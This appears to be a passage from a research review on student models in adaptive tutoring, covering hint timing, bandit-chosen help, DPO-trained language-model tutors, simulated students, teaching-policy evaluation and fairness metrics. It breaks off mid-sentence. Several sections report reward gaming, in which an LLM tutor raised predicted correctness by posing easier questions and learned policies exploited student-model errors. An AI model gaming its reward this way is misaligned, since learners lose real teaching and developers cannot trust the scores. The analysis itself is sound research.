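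In a trial with 123 students, both groups could ask for hints, and one also received hints triggered by the predictor. On a later test without hints, the 66 students who finished in that group averaged 18 minutes, and the 45 who finished in the other group averaged 29. The group with predictor-triggered hints also wrote shorter proofs, but the evidence for this is weaker. The reported p-value, the chance of seeing such a difference if the hints had no effect, was 0.04. That figure comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

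The trial can't show whether the timing of the hints or their number made the difference, because students in the first group received 34 hints on average and the others 14. To investigate this, Maniktala and colleagues looked at earlier semesters, when the tutor gave unrequested hints at random. Students who received more of those hints took longer on the final test (a correlation of 0.49). But the tutor gave hints on a fixed share of steps, so students who struggled and took more steps would have received more hints. A fair test would give a second group the same number of hints at random times.

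*Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022) addresses an unexpected problem that the hints also caused. A student who used a hint made an efficient step, so the predictor treated her as competent and stopped the help while she still needed it. Any tutor that learns from its own logs can have this problem. The new version gives half credit for progress made with a hint. If a hinted step raises the value of the position from 81 to 87, the predictor receives 84.

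In a second trial, the researchers analysed data from 73 students. Those with the improved predictor spent 64 minutes on the practice problems, compared with 90 for the others. On the final test, they applied rules more accurately (76% against 71%) and wrote shorter proofs, though the difference in length could have been due to chance. They took just as long as the others on the test, whereas the first trial had found a large saving in time.

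In *Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance*, Alam, Maniktala and colleagues (2024) used similar predictions to show students intermediate goals. Students who began with low proficiency later wrote shorter proofs than comparable students who did not get this help.

Razzaq and Heffernan found that learners learned reliably more when they had to ask for hints than when hints appeared automatically after an error. Errors rather than predictions triggered the automatic hints, so the result doesn't contradict the logic trials, but it does show that a tutor can interrupt too readily.

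*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a language-model tutor that analyses learners' handwritten work as they write but rarely interrupts. It made 5,047 analyses for 40 participants and sent nothing after 96% of them. It delivered 167 unrequested messages, and eight participants received none. Nearly all the messages corrected a mistake already on the page, so this tutor mostly reacted to errors instead of predicting them.

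Another rule uses the predicted chance of success with help. Maniktala and colleagues (2020) describe a programming tutor in which Ueno and Miyazawa adjusted the amount of help to each learner's predicted performance. Learners did best when the help brought their predicted chance of success to 0.5. Under that rule, Ben would get no reminder because he is already at 0.50, and Ana would get something stronger than a reminder.

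### Weighing the possible outcomes

A cutoff ignores what help costs the learner, such as the chance to work something out for herself. Decision theory includes such costs by giving every outcome a value. The tutor then compares the expected utility of its possible actions:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × value(outcome)

Suppose a designer assigns a value of 10 to a problem the learner solves alone, 7 to one she solves with a hint, and 0 to a failure. For Ben, waiting is worth 0.50 × 10 = 5.0 and the hint is worth 0.80 × 7 = 5.6, so the tutor gives the hint. Waiting is worth more than the hint for both Ana (2.0 against 1.75) and Carla (9.0 against 6.65), so the tutor gives neither of them a hint. If the designer lowered the value of a hinted solution from 7 to 6, Ben wouldn't get a hint either.

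DT Tutor, which Murray and colleagues described in 2004, used decision theory in this way to decide whether to give a hint. The arithmetic is easy, but the designer has to supply plausible probabilities for every outcome of every action and defend the values.

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model tutors, where the uncertainty is about which teaching strategy to use. One teacher might point to the mistake, while another might ask the learner to explain her reasoning. Suppose the first strategy has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Reply A scores 5 out of 5 under the first strategy but 1 under the second, and Reply B scores 4 under both. The weighted average is 3.4 for Reply A and 4 for Reply B, so the tutor sends Reply B, even though Reply A scores higher under the more likely strategy.

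Daheim and Gurevych had a tutor model write 32 replies at each point in a dialogue and a second language model score them. A separate model for judging teaching quality gave the replies with the best average score across plausible strategies a mean rating of 0.892, compared with 0.858 for replies without any selection. A more cautious rule, which picked the reply with the best worst-case score, reached only 0.809. The plausible strategies often included telling the learner the answer or saying something generic, and the cautious rule favoured replies that suited those strategies. The gain from averaging is small, and Daheim and Gurevych did not test either rule on real students.

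### Learning which hint works

A bandit algorithm learns which hints work by trying them, so a designer doesn't have to predict the effect of each one. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to try several machines to find out which pays best, but every try on a poor machine costs money. In tutoring software, each hint corresponds to a machine, and the learner's later success corresponds to the payout.

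Schmucker and colleagues used this method in six of CK-12's online science courses. For several months, whenever a learner's first answer was wrong, the software chose the help at random. The help could be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key terms, the removal of a wrong option, the first letter of the answer, or a prompt to try again. The software did this more than 23.8 million times with about a million learners, which gave the researchers enough data to compare 43,355 pieces of help on 10,210 questions.

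One biology question was about proteins in cell membranes:

| Help | Learners | Right on second attempt | Ability score at end of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 872 | 31.3% | −0.17 |
| Hint explaining "mono-" | 986 | 69.3% | 0.20 |
| Hint explaining "integral" | 940 | 25.5% | −0.22 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 940 | 77.4% | 0.09 |
| Definitions of "cytoplasm" and "protein" | 936 | 25.9% | −0.23 |

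All these learners had just got the question wrong, so a prediction of failure could not have helped the tutor choose a hint. One expert-written hint more than doubled their success, while another seems to have slightly reduced it. The paragraph hint worked best on the second attempt, perhaps because it nearly stated the answer. Learners who saw the "mono-" hint finished with a higher average ability score, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

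The best help therefore depends on the outcome that the designer chooses. Schmucker and colleagues considered seven, including success on the second attempt, success on the next question, the ability score and whether the learner completed the session. For the final system they combined two:

reward = 0.4 × (right on second attempt) + 0.6 × (ability score)

Differences between forms of help are much easier to detect in second-attempt success than in the ability score. The researchers found clear differences in second-attempt success for 70.5% of questions, but in the ability score for only 11.0%. Their algorithm therefore used the combined reward only when there was enough evidence, and otherwise chose the help with the best second-attempt results.

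This compromise has a drawback, because neither target was best for both outcomes. On 178 biology questions where the choice of help clearly affected ability scores, choosing help to improve second attempts gave 67.2% success and an average ability score of 0.250. Choosing help to improve ability gave 60.6% and 0.332. Both did better on both measures than random help, which gave 50.1% and 0.146.

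The researchers then tested the trained system in 166,000 live practice sessions, half of which used randomly chosen help. In biology, second-attempt success rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which learners reached the goal of ten right answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. Across the six courses, second-attempt success rose by 4 to 10 percentage points and session completion by 1 to 4. The smallest gain in completion, in physics, could be due to chance.

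This is strong evidence that the system chooses better than chance, but it doesn't show how much learners remembered later, because every outcome was measured in the same practice session. Some of the help also gave away part of the answer. For about a third of biology questions with typed answers, the system chose to reveal the first letter.

A better short-term measure may be hard to find. Prihar (2023), in *Integrating Personalized Learning into Online Education*, looked for features of learners' behaviour in ASSISTments that could stand in for a later test score. None worked better than whether the learner got the next problem right. In the CK-12 data, success on the second attempt had almost no correlation with success on the next question (0.04). A single answer is a noisy measure, which lowers the correlation, but the result is still a reason not to treat a successful second attempt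 as learning.

### The same hint for everyone

The system in the live test gave every learner the same help on a given question. A contextual bandit can also tailor the help to the learner, using data such as her ability estimate, response times and earlier results.

Personalising help has an advantage only if the best choice differs between learners. Suppose a hint raises weaker learners' success rate by 20 points and stronger learners' by 5, and no other help does better for either group. The tutor should give everyone that hint, even though it helps weaker learners much more.

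Schmucker and colleagues tested whether switching some learners away from the best overall choice would improve their results, using about 7,500 pieces of help. Personalised choice significantly improved second-attempt success in three cases and ability scores in one. It never significantly improved the combined reward or session completion.

Personalisation might still help in other subjects. Most of the questions tested whether a learner remembered a term, and hints for longer problems may suit some learners much better than others. The study often had only a few hundred results for each piece of help, so it could have missed small benefits. The software also had to choose from existing help, and for some questions none of it worked better than asking the learner to try again. Schmucker and colleagues conclude that this system would probably gain more from better hints than from a more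 complicated way of choosing them.

### Training a tutor on predicted answers

Language models can write new help for each learner instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used a student model's predictions to train a language-model tutor. They worked with MathDial, a collection of dialogues about math problems in which paid workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students.

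At each point in a dialogue, the researchers collected four possible tutor replies: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller Llama models. They scored each reply in two ways. LLMKT, a language model trained for knowledge tracing in dialogues, predicted the chance that the student's next answer would be right. GPT-4o marked the reply from 1 to 10 against a teaching rubric, which covered accuracy, whether the reply moved the student forward, and whether it identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. After converting the mark to a scale from 0 to 1, they combined the two:

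score = 0.5 × predicted correctness + 0.5 × rubric mark

When two replies differed by more than 0.1, they became a training pair with a winner and a loser. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, to imitate GPT-4o's replies. They then used 9,662 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss:

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the winning and losing replies, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable and the loser less so, relative to the starting model. The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The researchers set it low, at 0.1, because predicted correctness hardly rose at higher values.

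The results cover 3,101 tutor turns from dialogues that they had kept out of training:

| Tutor | Predicted correctness | Rubric mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama trained on human replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama trained on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama after DPO | **0.65** | 9.37 |

The trained model matched GPT-4o on the rubric and raised predicted correctness by a third. But LLMKT produced the predictions for both the training and this test. If LLMKT overestimates students' success after a certain kind of reply, DPO will train the tutor to write more such replies, and the test will score them as improvements.

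### An easier question about strawberries

One dialogue shows how the score can rise. Chloe buys chocolate-dipped strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has to find her profit on 50 dozen. Her profit is $10 a dozen, or $500 in total, but the student forgets what she paid and says it is $60 a dozen.

| Tutor | Reply | Predicted correctness | Rubric mark |
|---|---|---|---|
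| Human | Points out that the strawberries cost money and asks the student to try again | 0.33 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Works out a profit of $5 per half dozen and asks for the total profit | 0.59 | 10 |
| Llama after DPO | Asks for the cost of half a dozen, which is $50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 |

GPT-4o's reply scores 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.795, and the trained model's scores 0.92. The rubric marks are equal, so the whole difference comes from predicted correctness. The trained model's question is also much easier, and a student can halve 50 without understanding that profit means income minus cost.

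That may still be good teaching. Tutors often break a problem into smaller steps, and GPT-4o's reply gave away half the solution. But a reply can score well either by helping the student understand or by asking less of the student. In the Rasch model, a learner of ability 0 has a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 73% chance on one of difficulty −1. A tutor could switch from the harder item to the easier one and raise predicted correctness by 46 percentage points without teaching the learner anything. Asking the same follow-up question after each reply would make the comparison fairer.

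Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that their tutor raises predicted correctness mainly by posing more manageable tasks. They also found that many of its questions needed more than simple arithmetic, such as how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute. The rubric discourages trivial questions to some extent. Rubric marks generally fell when the researchers gave predicted correctness more weight.

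Two university students also compared replies at 50 points in ten dialogues, without knowing which tutor had written them. They ranked the trained model's replies as most likely to lead to a right answer and gave them the highest rubric marks. However, their rankings barely agreed with LLMKT's, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, that is equivalent to ordering 54% of pairs the same way and 46% the opposite way. The two raters agreed with each other even less, at 0.06, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether LLMKT or the raters were right.

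LLMKT has some predictive ability, with an AUC of 0.76 on MathDial, but the answers it predicted came from GPT-3.5 simulating a student. No real student used the trained tutor, and nobody measured learning, which Scarlatos and colleagues call the most important gap in their work.

### How well simulated students stand in for real ones

The same research group later compared simulated students with real ones in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), using about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi. They gave language models each conversation up to a certain point, had them write the student's next message, and compared it with what the real student wrote.

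GPT-4.1, given only general instructions to act like a student, matched the real student's reply in being right or wrong 59% of the time. Models fine-tuned on real conversations did slightly worse, at 56% to 58%, but were much better at imitating students' language and behaviour. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same error only 2% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model only 8%. A tutor trained on these simulated students would get little practice with the misunderstandings that real learners have.

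The researchers also trained some simulated students directly on the average of their evaluation scores. Most scores rose a little, but the share of matching errors fell, from 8% to 6% for the smaller model. They warn that a model trained this way can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, and recommend checks by human experts.

Other researchers are trying to build better simulators. *PEARL* (2026) separates a simulated student's understanding from its decisions about what to do. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of chess players, English learners and mathematics students, then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. For each recorded mistake, the tutor explained the position and the simulated player chose again. A chess program rated both moves, and the tutor's reward depended on how much better the new one was. Because the position stayed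 the same, the tutor couldn't earn a higher reward by setting an easier problem.

Eight competitive chess players judged the resulting explanations and found no seriously misleading errors in 90.5% of them, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. The new tutor also received the highest ratings for teaching and personalisation. But its reward also penalised mistakes about the board and favoured the intended teaching style. The reward for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 did neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better simulator.

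The simulator also has a weakness when used to test explanations. Yang and colleagues measured how often it gave the correct move or answer after receiving guidance, which was 91% of the time in chess. They did not compare this with what the real players did after reading the same guidance. A simulated player that understood every explanation would get a perfect score, but it could not show which explanations confuse people.

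## Why better predictions may not produce more learning

A student model can predict answers well and still be no help in deciding what to teach. In *Your model is predictive*, González-Brenes and Huang built an extreme example from the logs of a commercial mathematics program for middle schools. They fitted a simplified PFA model that counts only a learner's earlier right answers, then kept the skills for which this count had no effect on the prediction. The model had an AUC of 0.85 on those skills only because it distinguished hard skills from easy ones. Its predictions never changed with practice, so a tutor that used them to decide when to stop would end practice on easy skills at once and never end it on hard ones.

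The list of skills with the higher AUC can also be the wrong one to use. González-Brenes and Huang compared a list of 27 skills with a finer list of 90, which had the higher AUC (0.74 against 0.69). But when they replayed the logs with a cutoff of 0.60 on predicted correctness, the finer list would have given each learner about 88 items instead of 56, and the later success rate was lower (36% instead of 41%). The extra items might be worthwhile if the finer skills need separate practice, but the AUC can't show whether they do.

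### Policies that exploit a model's errors

Developers can't try thousands of teaching policies on real learners, so they often test them on a student model and keep the one with the best predicted result. That policy may have scored best because of an error in the model.

In standard Bayesian knowledge tracing, for example, every item on a skill is assumed to have the same chance of teaching it. Suppose that chance is 0.10 and a tutor has ten minutes to teach two-step equations. It can set five ordinary problems that take two minutes each, or twenty trivial ones, like 1 + 2x = 3, that take thirty seconds each. The model predicts that the ordinary problems would teach the skill to 41% of the learners who lack it, and the trivial ones to 88%. A policy optimised using this model would therefore choose the trivial problems, even though a learner can solve them by trying x = 1. The model may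 have predicted answers well until then, because no earlier learner had practised this way.

Chance can also make a hint look more effective than it is. Suppose a developer tests each of 20 hints on 100 learners, and every hint really teaches a skill to 10% of learners. The best-looking hint will typically appear to teach it to about 16%.

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, found a large gap of this kind in real logs. They used the Rasch model to work out the ideal difficulty for each learner, on a scale that gives more credit for right answers to harder items. The Rasch model predicted that the resulting policy would score 0.787. An estimate from learners' logged answers gave it only 0.537, less than the 0.641 of the policy already in use, so adopting it would probably have made the software worse.

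Language-model tutors may be especially prone to this problem, because developers often both train and test them on simulated students. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that few researchers have measured how realistic these simulations are.

### Rewards that favour easy items

Even with a perfect student model, a policy can pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the software earns one point for each right answer. For a learner of ability 0, the Rasch model gives the expected points in the second column:

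| Item difficulty | One point per right answer | Points weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | **0.88** | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The software would always choose the easiest item, much as the language-model tutor in the previous section raised predicted correctness by asking easier questions.

The third column uses the reward that Girard and colleagues propose. A right answer earns the item's difficulty minus that of the easiest item available, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The best choice is now an item that the learner has a 50% chance of getting right. This is more sensible, but the best difficulty oddly depends on the easiest item available. Adding an item of difficulty −4 to the collection would lower the best difficulty for the same learner from 0 to about −0.8, where she has a 69% chance of answering correctly.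 Girard and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures a balance between challenge and success and doesn't directly measure learning.

*PedagoReLearn* (2026) describes a simulated tutor trained with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward over time. The tutor could teach, quiz or review. It earned 1 point for each right quiz answer and 500 for bringing the simulated learner to mastery, and lost 1 point per step. The learner reached mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed or random order, and the tutor quizzed more than it taught or reviewed. The paper attributes the extra quizzing to the points for right answers, but the evidence is thin. Quizzes made up only 36% to 39% of the actions, when an even split would be 33%, and the bonus for mastery was far larger than anything the tutor could earn from quizzes. The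 simulation also left out forgetting, so the tutor had little to gain from review.

A reward can also measure a real outcome other than learning. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, tested learned policies on 2,000 players of a fractions game. The best adaptive policy raised players' achievement score by 32%, but the score depended on how many levels they completed, and they could complete more levels without understanding fractions better.

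### Data shaped by earlier decisions

A tutor's decisions determine which answers it collects. If the software keeps Ana on two-step equations after she has learned them, her run of right answers will reveal the mistake. If it moves her on too early, she stops answering items on that skill, so the log has no later answers that could reveal the mistake. Retraining the model on more logs of the same kind won't help, because they lack those answers too.

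Learners can also improve without the average success rate in the log rising. Suppose half the learners start at 80% right, improve to 90% and leave after five items, while the other half improve from 40% to 60% over ten items. The average is 60% on the first item, when everyone is practising, and still 60% on the tenth, when only the learners who started at 40% remain. A developer who looked at these averages might conclude that the practice taught nothing, even though every learner improved.

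González-Brenes and Huang could replay their stopping rules because the program they studied didn't adapt to learners. Its logs therefore included answers that an adaptive tutor would never have collected.

Where a tutor does adapt, researchers can partly compensate by weighting the logged answers. If the old policy gave an item to 10% of learners like Ana and a new policy would give it to 50%, each logged answer to that item counts five times in the estimate for the new policy. If the old policy gave the item to only 1% of such learners, each answer counts 50 times, and a few lucky guesses can determine the estimate. If the old policy never gave them the item, there are no answers to weight.

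Girard and colleagues use this method on four large datasets, adding another weight to correct for learners who drop out. They have to estimate how the old software chose items, since the logs don't record its rule. They also estimate each learner's ability from her whole record, including answers she gave after the software chose the item. A live tutor wouldn't have those later answers, so it might choose less well than the estimates suggest.

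A more reliable remedy is to collect the missing evidence. The software can make a small share of its decisions at random, or occasionally ask about skills that learners have already mastered, as the progress tests in ALEKS do.

### Testing a policy under several student models

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed a check that developers can make before they involve any learners. A policy tends to look good when the model used to design it also simulates the learners. The developer therefore fits several plausible student models to past data, uses each one to simulate a class, and tries every policy on every class. The table below shows invented average scores, out of 100, on a final test:

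| Policy | Simulated with Bayesian knowledge tracing | Simulated with PFA | Simulated with DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive order, designed with Bayesian knowledge tracing | **82** | 64 | 59 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 71 | **69** | **67** |

The adaptive order leads by 11 points in the first column but trails by 5 and 8 points under the other two models. A developer who looked only at the first column would choose it. It could still be the better policy, but only if Bayesian knowledge tracing describes these learners best. A policy that led under all three models would be a safer choice for a classroom trial.

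The method can't detect an error that all the models share, as the same researchers discovered with a fractions tutor. Their new policy assigned the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills a pupil seemed to have mastered. The simulations predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points. In an experiment with 220 fourth and fifth graders, the group using the new policy averaged 7.97 points and the comparison group averaged 8.12.

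Every model had assumed that the problems would take as long as they had in earlier data. But earlier pupils had usually reached the quick problems after plenty of practice, and pupils who met them at the start took much longer. The experiment's pupils also differed from the earlier ones. The policy had exploited an error in the models, despite a test designed to prevent this.

### The record of reinforcement learning

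Two years later, the three researchers reviewed experiments that tested policies from reinforcement learning and related methods on real learners. They reported that in 21 of 36 studies, at least one learned policy significantly outperformed every baseline, meaning every other policy in the comparison. (Their categories add up to 40 studies, and elsewhere they count 41, but 21 is more than half of any of the totals.) Four more studies found a benefit only for low-performing learners, and one found a baseline significantly better.

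Success depended heavily on what the software was ordering. For independent facts, such as foreign words and their translations, learned policies beat the baselines in 11 of 14 studies. For choices between types of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem, they beat them in 4 of 10 studies, and another 4 studies found a benefit for low-performing learners. No study of interdependent topics, like those in a mathematics course, found a policy that beat all its baselines.

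The successful studies tended to give the software only a few possible actions, or to use established psychology in the student model. Research on memory, for instance, shows that people remember words better when reviews are spread out, so the software can use a model of forgetting to schedule reviews. The learners were often new to the material, which left more room for improvement and made their starting points more alike. Some researchers had also tested their policies under several models in advance.

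However, 71% of the studies that found a benefit had tested the learned policy only against a random order or other weak policies, compared with 35% of the studies that found no benefit. In classrooms, only three of 15 studies found a clear advantage for all learners. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence for replacing a well-designed mathematics course with a learned order.

### Two field experiments

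Two later trials tested, on a larger scale, using machine learning to choose practice problems. Klausmann, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran theirs on an online platform where college-level students revised for a final exam (*Can machine learning solve the challenge of adaptive learning*). Chung, Zhang and colleagues taught Python in ten Taipei high schools (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*).

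| | Exam revision | Python course |
|---|---|---|
| Learners analysed | 4,365 | 770 |
| Period | July to November 2021 | January to June 2025 |
| Comparison group | Random tasks | Fixed order, easy to hard |
| Adaptive groups | Tasks chosen for the average learner, or for each individual | Difficulty chosen for each individual |
| Outcome | Tasks attempted and tasks right on the platform | Written exam without digital devices |
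| Effect | No significant difference | 0.15 standard deviations higher |

The revision platform used two neural networks. One predicted whether a learner would get a task right, and the other predicted how many more tasks she would do afterwards. The software looked for tasks that would keep learners working and that they would get right about 70% of the time. Learners in the random group attempted 132 tasks on average and got about 74 right. Those in the average-learner group attempted 112 and got about 74 right, and those in the individual group attempted 143 and got about 83 right. Differences of this size could matter if they were real, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

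The trial also wasn't a fair test of accurate prediction. The networks had an average AUC of 0.70 in tests on past data, but on most days of the experiment they did no better than chance, even though the researchers retrained them every night. Klausmann and colleagues suggest that the networks had too few answers from each learner, that one network for everybody was too general, and that the data left out important facts about learners. The policy may also have contributed, because it is harder for the model to rank tasks if the software picks ones with similar predicted chances of success.

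In the Taipei course, every student had the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o, so the trial measured only the effect of problem order. Right-or-wrong marks helped little in choosing the order, because students rarely write a working program on the first try. Instead, a language model counted each student's serious attempts, ignoring changes such as spacing and typing corrections. The student model used this count to update its estimates of the student's starting level, learning speed and eventual limit. The software then simulated many sequences of easier and harder problems, chose the one with the best predicted result, gave the student the first problem in that sequence, and repeated the process.

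The effect of 0.15 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion relies on general estimates of how much students learn in a year, so it is only a rough guide for a new programming course. The analysis leaves out 277 of the 1,047 participants, including those who dropped out, though dropout rates were similar in the two groups.

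It is less clear why the adaptive order worked. Students in that group spent more time on the problems and made more attempts, which statistically accounts for almost the whole gain. But nobody assigned study time at random, so other differences between students could explain why those who spent more time learned more. The adaptive group also received harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, but their evidence is a pilot analysis of 28 students, which is far too small to rule it out.

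The two trials may not conflict. The Taipei groups completed almost exactly the same number of problems, so if Chung and colleagues had used that as their outcome, they too would have found no effect. Because the revision trial had no separate test of learning, it could have missed an improvement in what learners knew.

If the difference is real, it has several plausible causes. The Taipei software had richer information about each student, and the course offered a certificate that gave students a reason to keep going. Beginners in that course gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with previous Python experience gained almost nothing. The learners on the revision platform were preparing for an exam on courses they had already taken, so they may have had less to gain from a better order. Neither trial varied these factors separately, so these explanations remain guesses.

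### What a trial has to measure

To show that a teaching policy improves learning, a trial should assign learners to policies at random and later test them all without help.

The analysis should include everyone assigned to each policy, whether or not they finished, to avoid the selection problem that affects comparisons of mastery thresholds. Both groups should also answer the same test questions.

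The hint experiment by Schmucker and colleagues used random assignment but did not include a later test without help. A delayed test matters because early advantages can fade. In ALEKS, the benefit of a stricter mastery threshold faded within weeks. The Taipei exam was unaided, but it came at the end of the course, months after the first topics and soon after the last, so it only partly tested lasting knowledge.

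Tests before and after teaching can also show whether a more heavily optimised policy teaches better. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared policies for a probability tutor in a real class. One policy, learned from a fairly small set of student examples, let students choose how to work on each problem and overruled them only when their choice differed from its own. Students taught with this policy scored higher on the final test than a similar group whose tutor gave no adaptive guidance. After adjustment for earlier scores, they also did better than a group taught with a reinforcement-learning policy, which was trained on far more data and overruled students more than twice as often. The study used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to reach significance, so the result needs repeating.

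Trials also need more learners than many researchers can recruit. A simple two-group trial needs about 1,400 learners to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or somewhat fewer if earlier test scores explain part of the variation. The Taipei trial, with 770 learners, had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect that size. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the true gain may well be smaller than 0.15.

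## Whether predictions are equally good for different groups

A model that predicts well on average may still predict badly for some learners. Researchers check for this by comparing its predictions across groups, such as girls and boys or richer and poorer pupils. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set aside some Eedi data for testing. In that data, learners eligible for free school meals or similar support answered 52.9% of items correctly, and other learners answered 60.0% correctly.

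That gap exists in the learners' answers before any model makes a prediction. A model's predictions can reflect the gap accurately, exaggerate it or hide it, and which of these counts as unfair depends on which common measure of fairness is used.

### The measures

The simplest check is to calculate the AUC separately for each group. If it is 0.78 for one group and 0.74 for another, the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well in the second group.

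Two groups can have the same AUC and still be treated differently at particular cutoffs. To see this, suppose the software predicts "right" whenever the predicted correctness passes a cutoff. The hit rate is the share of right answers that it predicted would be right, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it predicted would be right. Lowering the cutoff raises both. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff, and the AUC is the area under that curve. ABROCA, short for Absolute Between-ROC Area, is the area between two groups' curves:

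ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here ROC_A(x) is Group A's hit rate when its false-alarm rate is x. If Group A's curve is 0.04 higher than the other group's over the left half of the graph and 0.04 lower over the right half, the two AUCs are equal but ABROCA is 0.04.

Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts success in each group, whatever happens afterwards:

parity gap = P(predicted right | Group A) − P(predicted right | Group B)

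Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, takes the actual result into account. The hit rates must match, and so must the false-alarm rates:

P(predicted right | Group A, actually right) = P(predicted right | Group B, actually right)

P(predicted right | Group A, actually wrong) = P(predicted right | Group B, actually wrong)

Calibration within groups means testing calibration separately for each group. Among eligible learners with a prediction of 0.80, 80% should answer correctly, as should 80% of other learners with that prediction.

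### Why they conflict

Suppose a tutor's "right" predictions come true 75% of the time in both Eedi groups, and its hit rate is 80% in both. That sounds fair, but the false-alarm rates can't then be equal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the equation that connects these quantities:

false-alarm rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × hit rate

In both groups, 75% of "right" predictions come true and the hit rate is 0.80, but the base rates differ. For learners who aren't eligible, the base rate is 0.600, so the false-alarm rate is 0.600/0.400 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40. For eligible learners, the base rate is 0.529, so the false-alarm rate is 0.529/0.471 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.80 = 0.30. The tutor would therefore fail to predict 40% of the mistakes made by learners who aren't eligible and 30% of those made by eligible learners. A developer could force both false-alarm rates to 0.40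 and keep the hit rates at 0.80, but "right" predictions would then come true only 69% of the time for eligible learners.

The same conflict arises when predictions are probabilities with no cutoff. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are that predictions are calibrated within each group, that answers that turn out right have the same average prediction in both groups, and that answers that turn out wrong do too.

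A few lines of algebra show why. Let r be a group's average prediction for its right answers and w its average prediction for its wrong ones. In a calibrated model, the average prediction for the whole group equals its base rate, so b = br + (1 − b)w. This rearranges to:

b / (1 − b) = w / (1 − r)

The left side is 1.50 for one Eedi group and 1.12 for the other, so r and w can't both be the same in the two groups unless r = 1 and w = 0, which would mean the model never makes a mistake. For example, if r is 0.70 in both groups, w has to be 0.45 in the first and 0.34 in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

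Statistical parity is even harder to defend here, because it would require the model to predict success equally often for both groups even though one group succeeds more often.

The AUC can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the model. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that it depends on how much the true chances vary within a group. Suppose half of Group A have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have 10%, while half of Group B have 60% and half have 40%. A model that gave every learner's exact chance would have an AUC of 0.90 in Group A and 0.60 in Group B, and no other model could do better for either group.

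Calibration within groups seems the most important of these measures for software that acts on a cutoff, because without it the same estimate means different things for different groups. But it isn't enough on its own, because a model that predicted each group's base rate for everyone in it would also be calibrated.

### Gaps that appear by chance

ABROCA can be well above zero by chance, even when a model predicts equally well for both groups, because it adds up absolute differences between the two curves and random variation therefore doesn't cancel out. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model with a true AUC of 0.80 for each of two equally large groups, so the correct ABROCA was zero. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test answers, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The problem was worse when the groups differed in size,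 or when there were far more right answers than wrong ones or the reverse.

An ABROCA of 0.04 could therefore be strong evidence of a difference in a large dataset and no evidence at all in a small one. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a permutation test to tell them apart:

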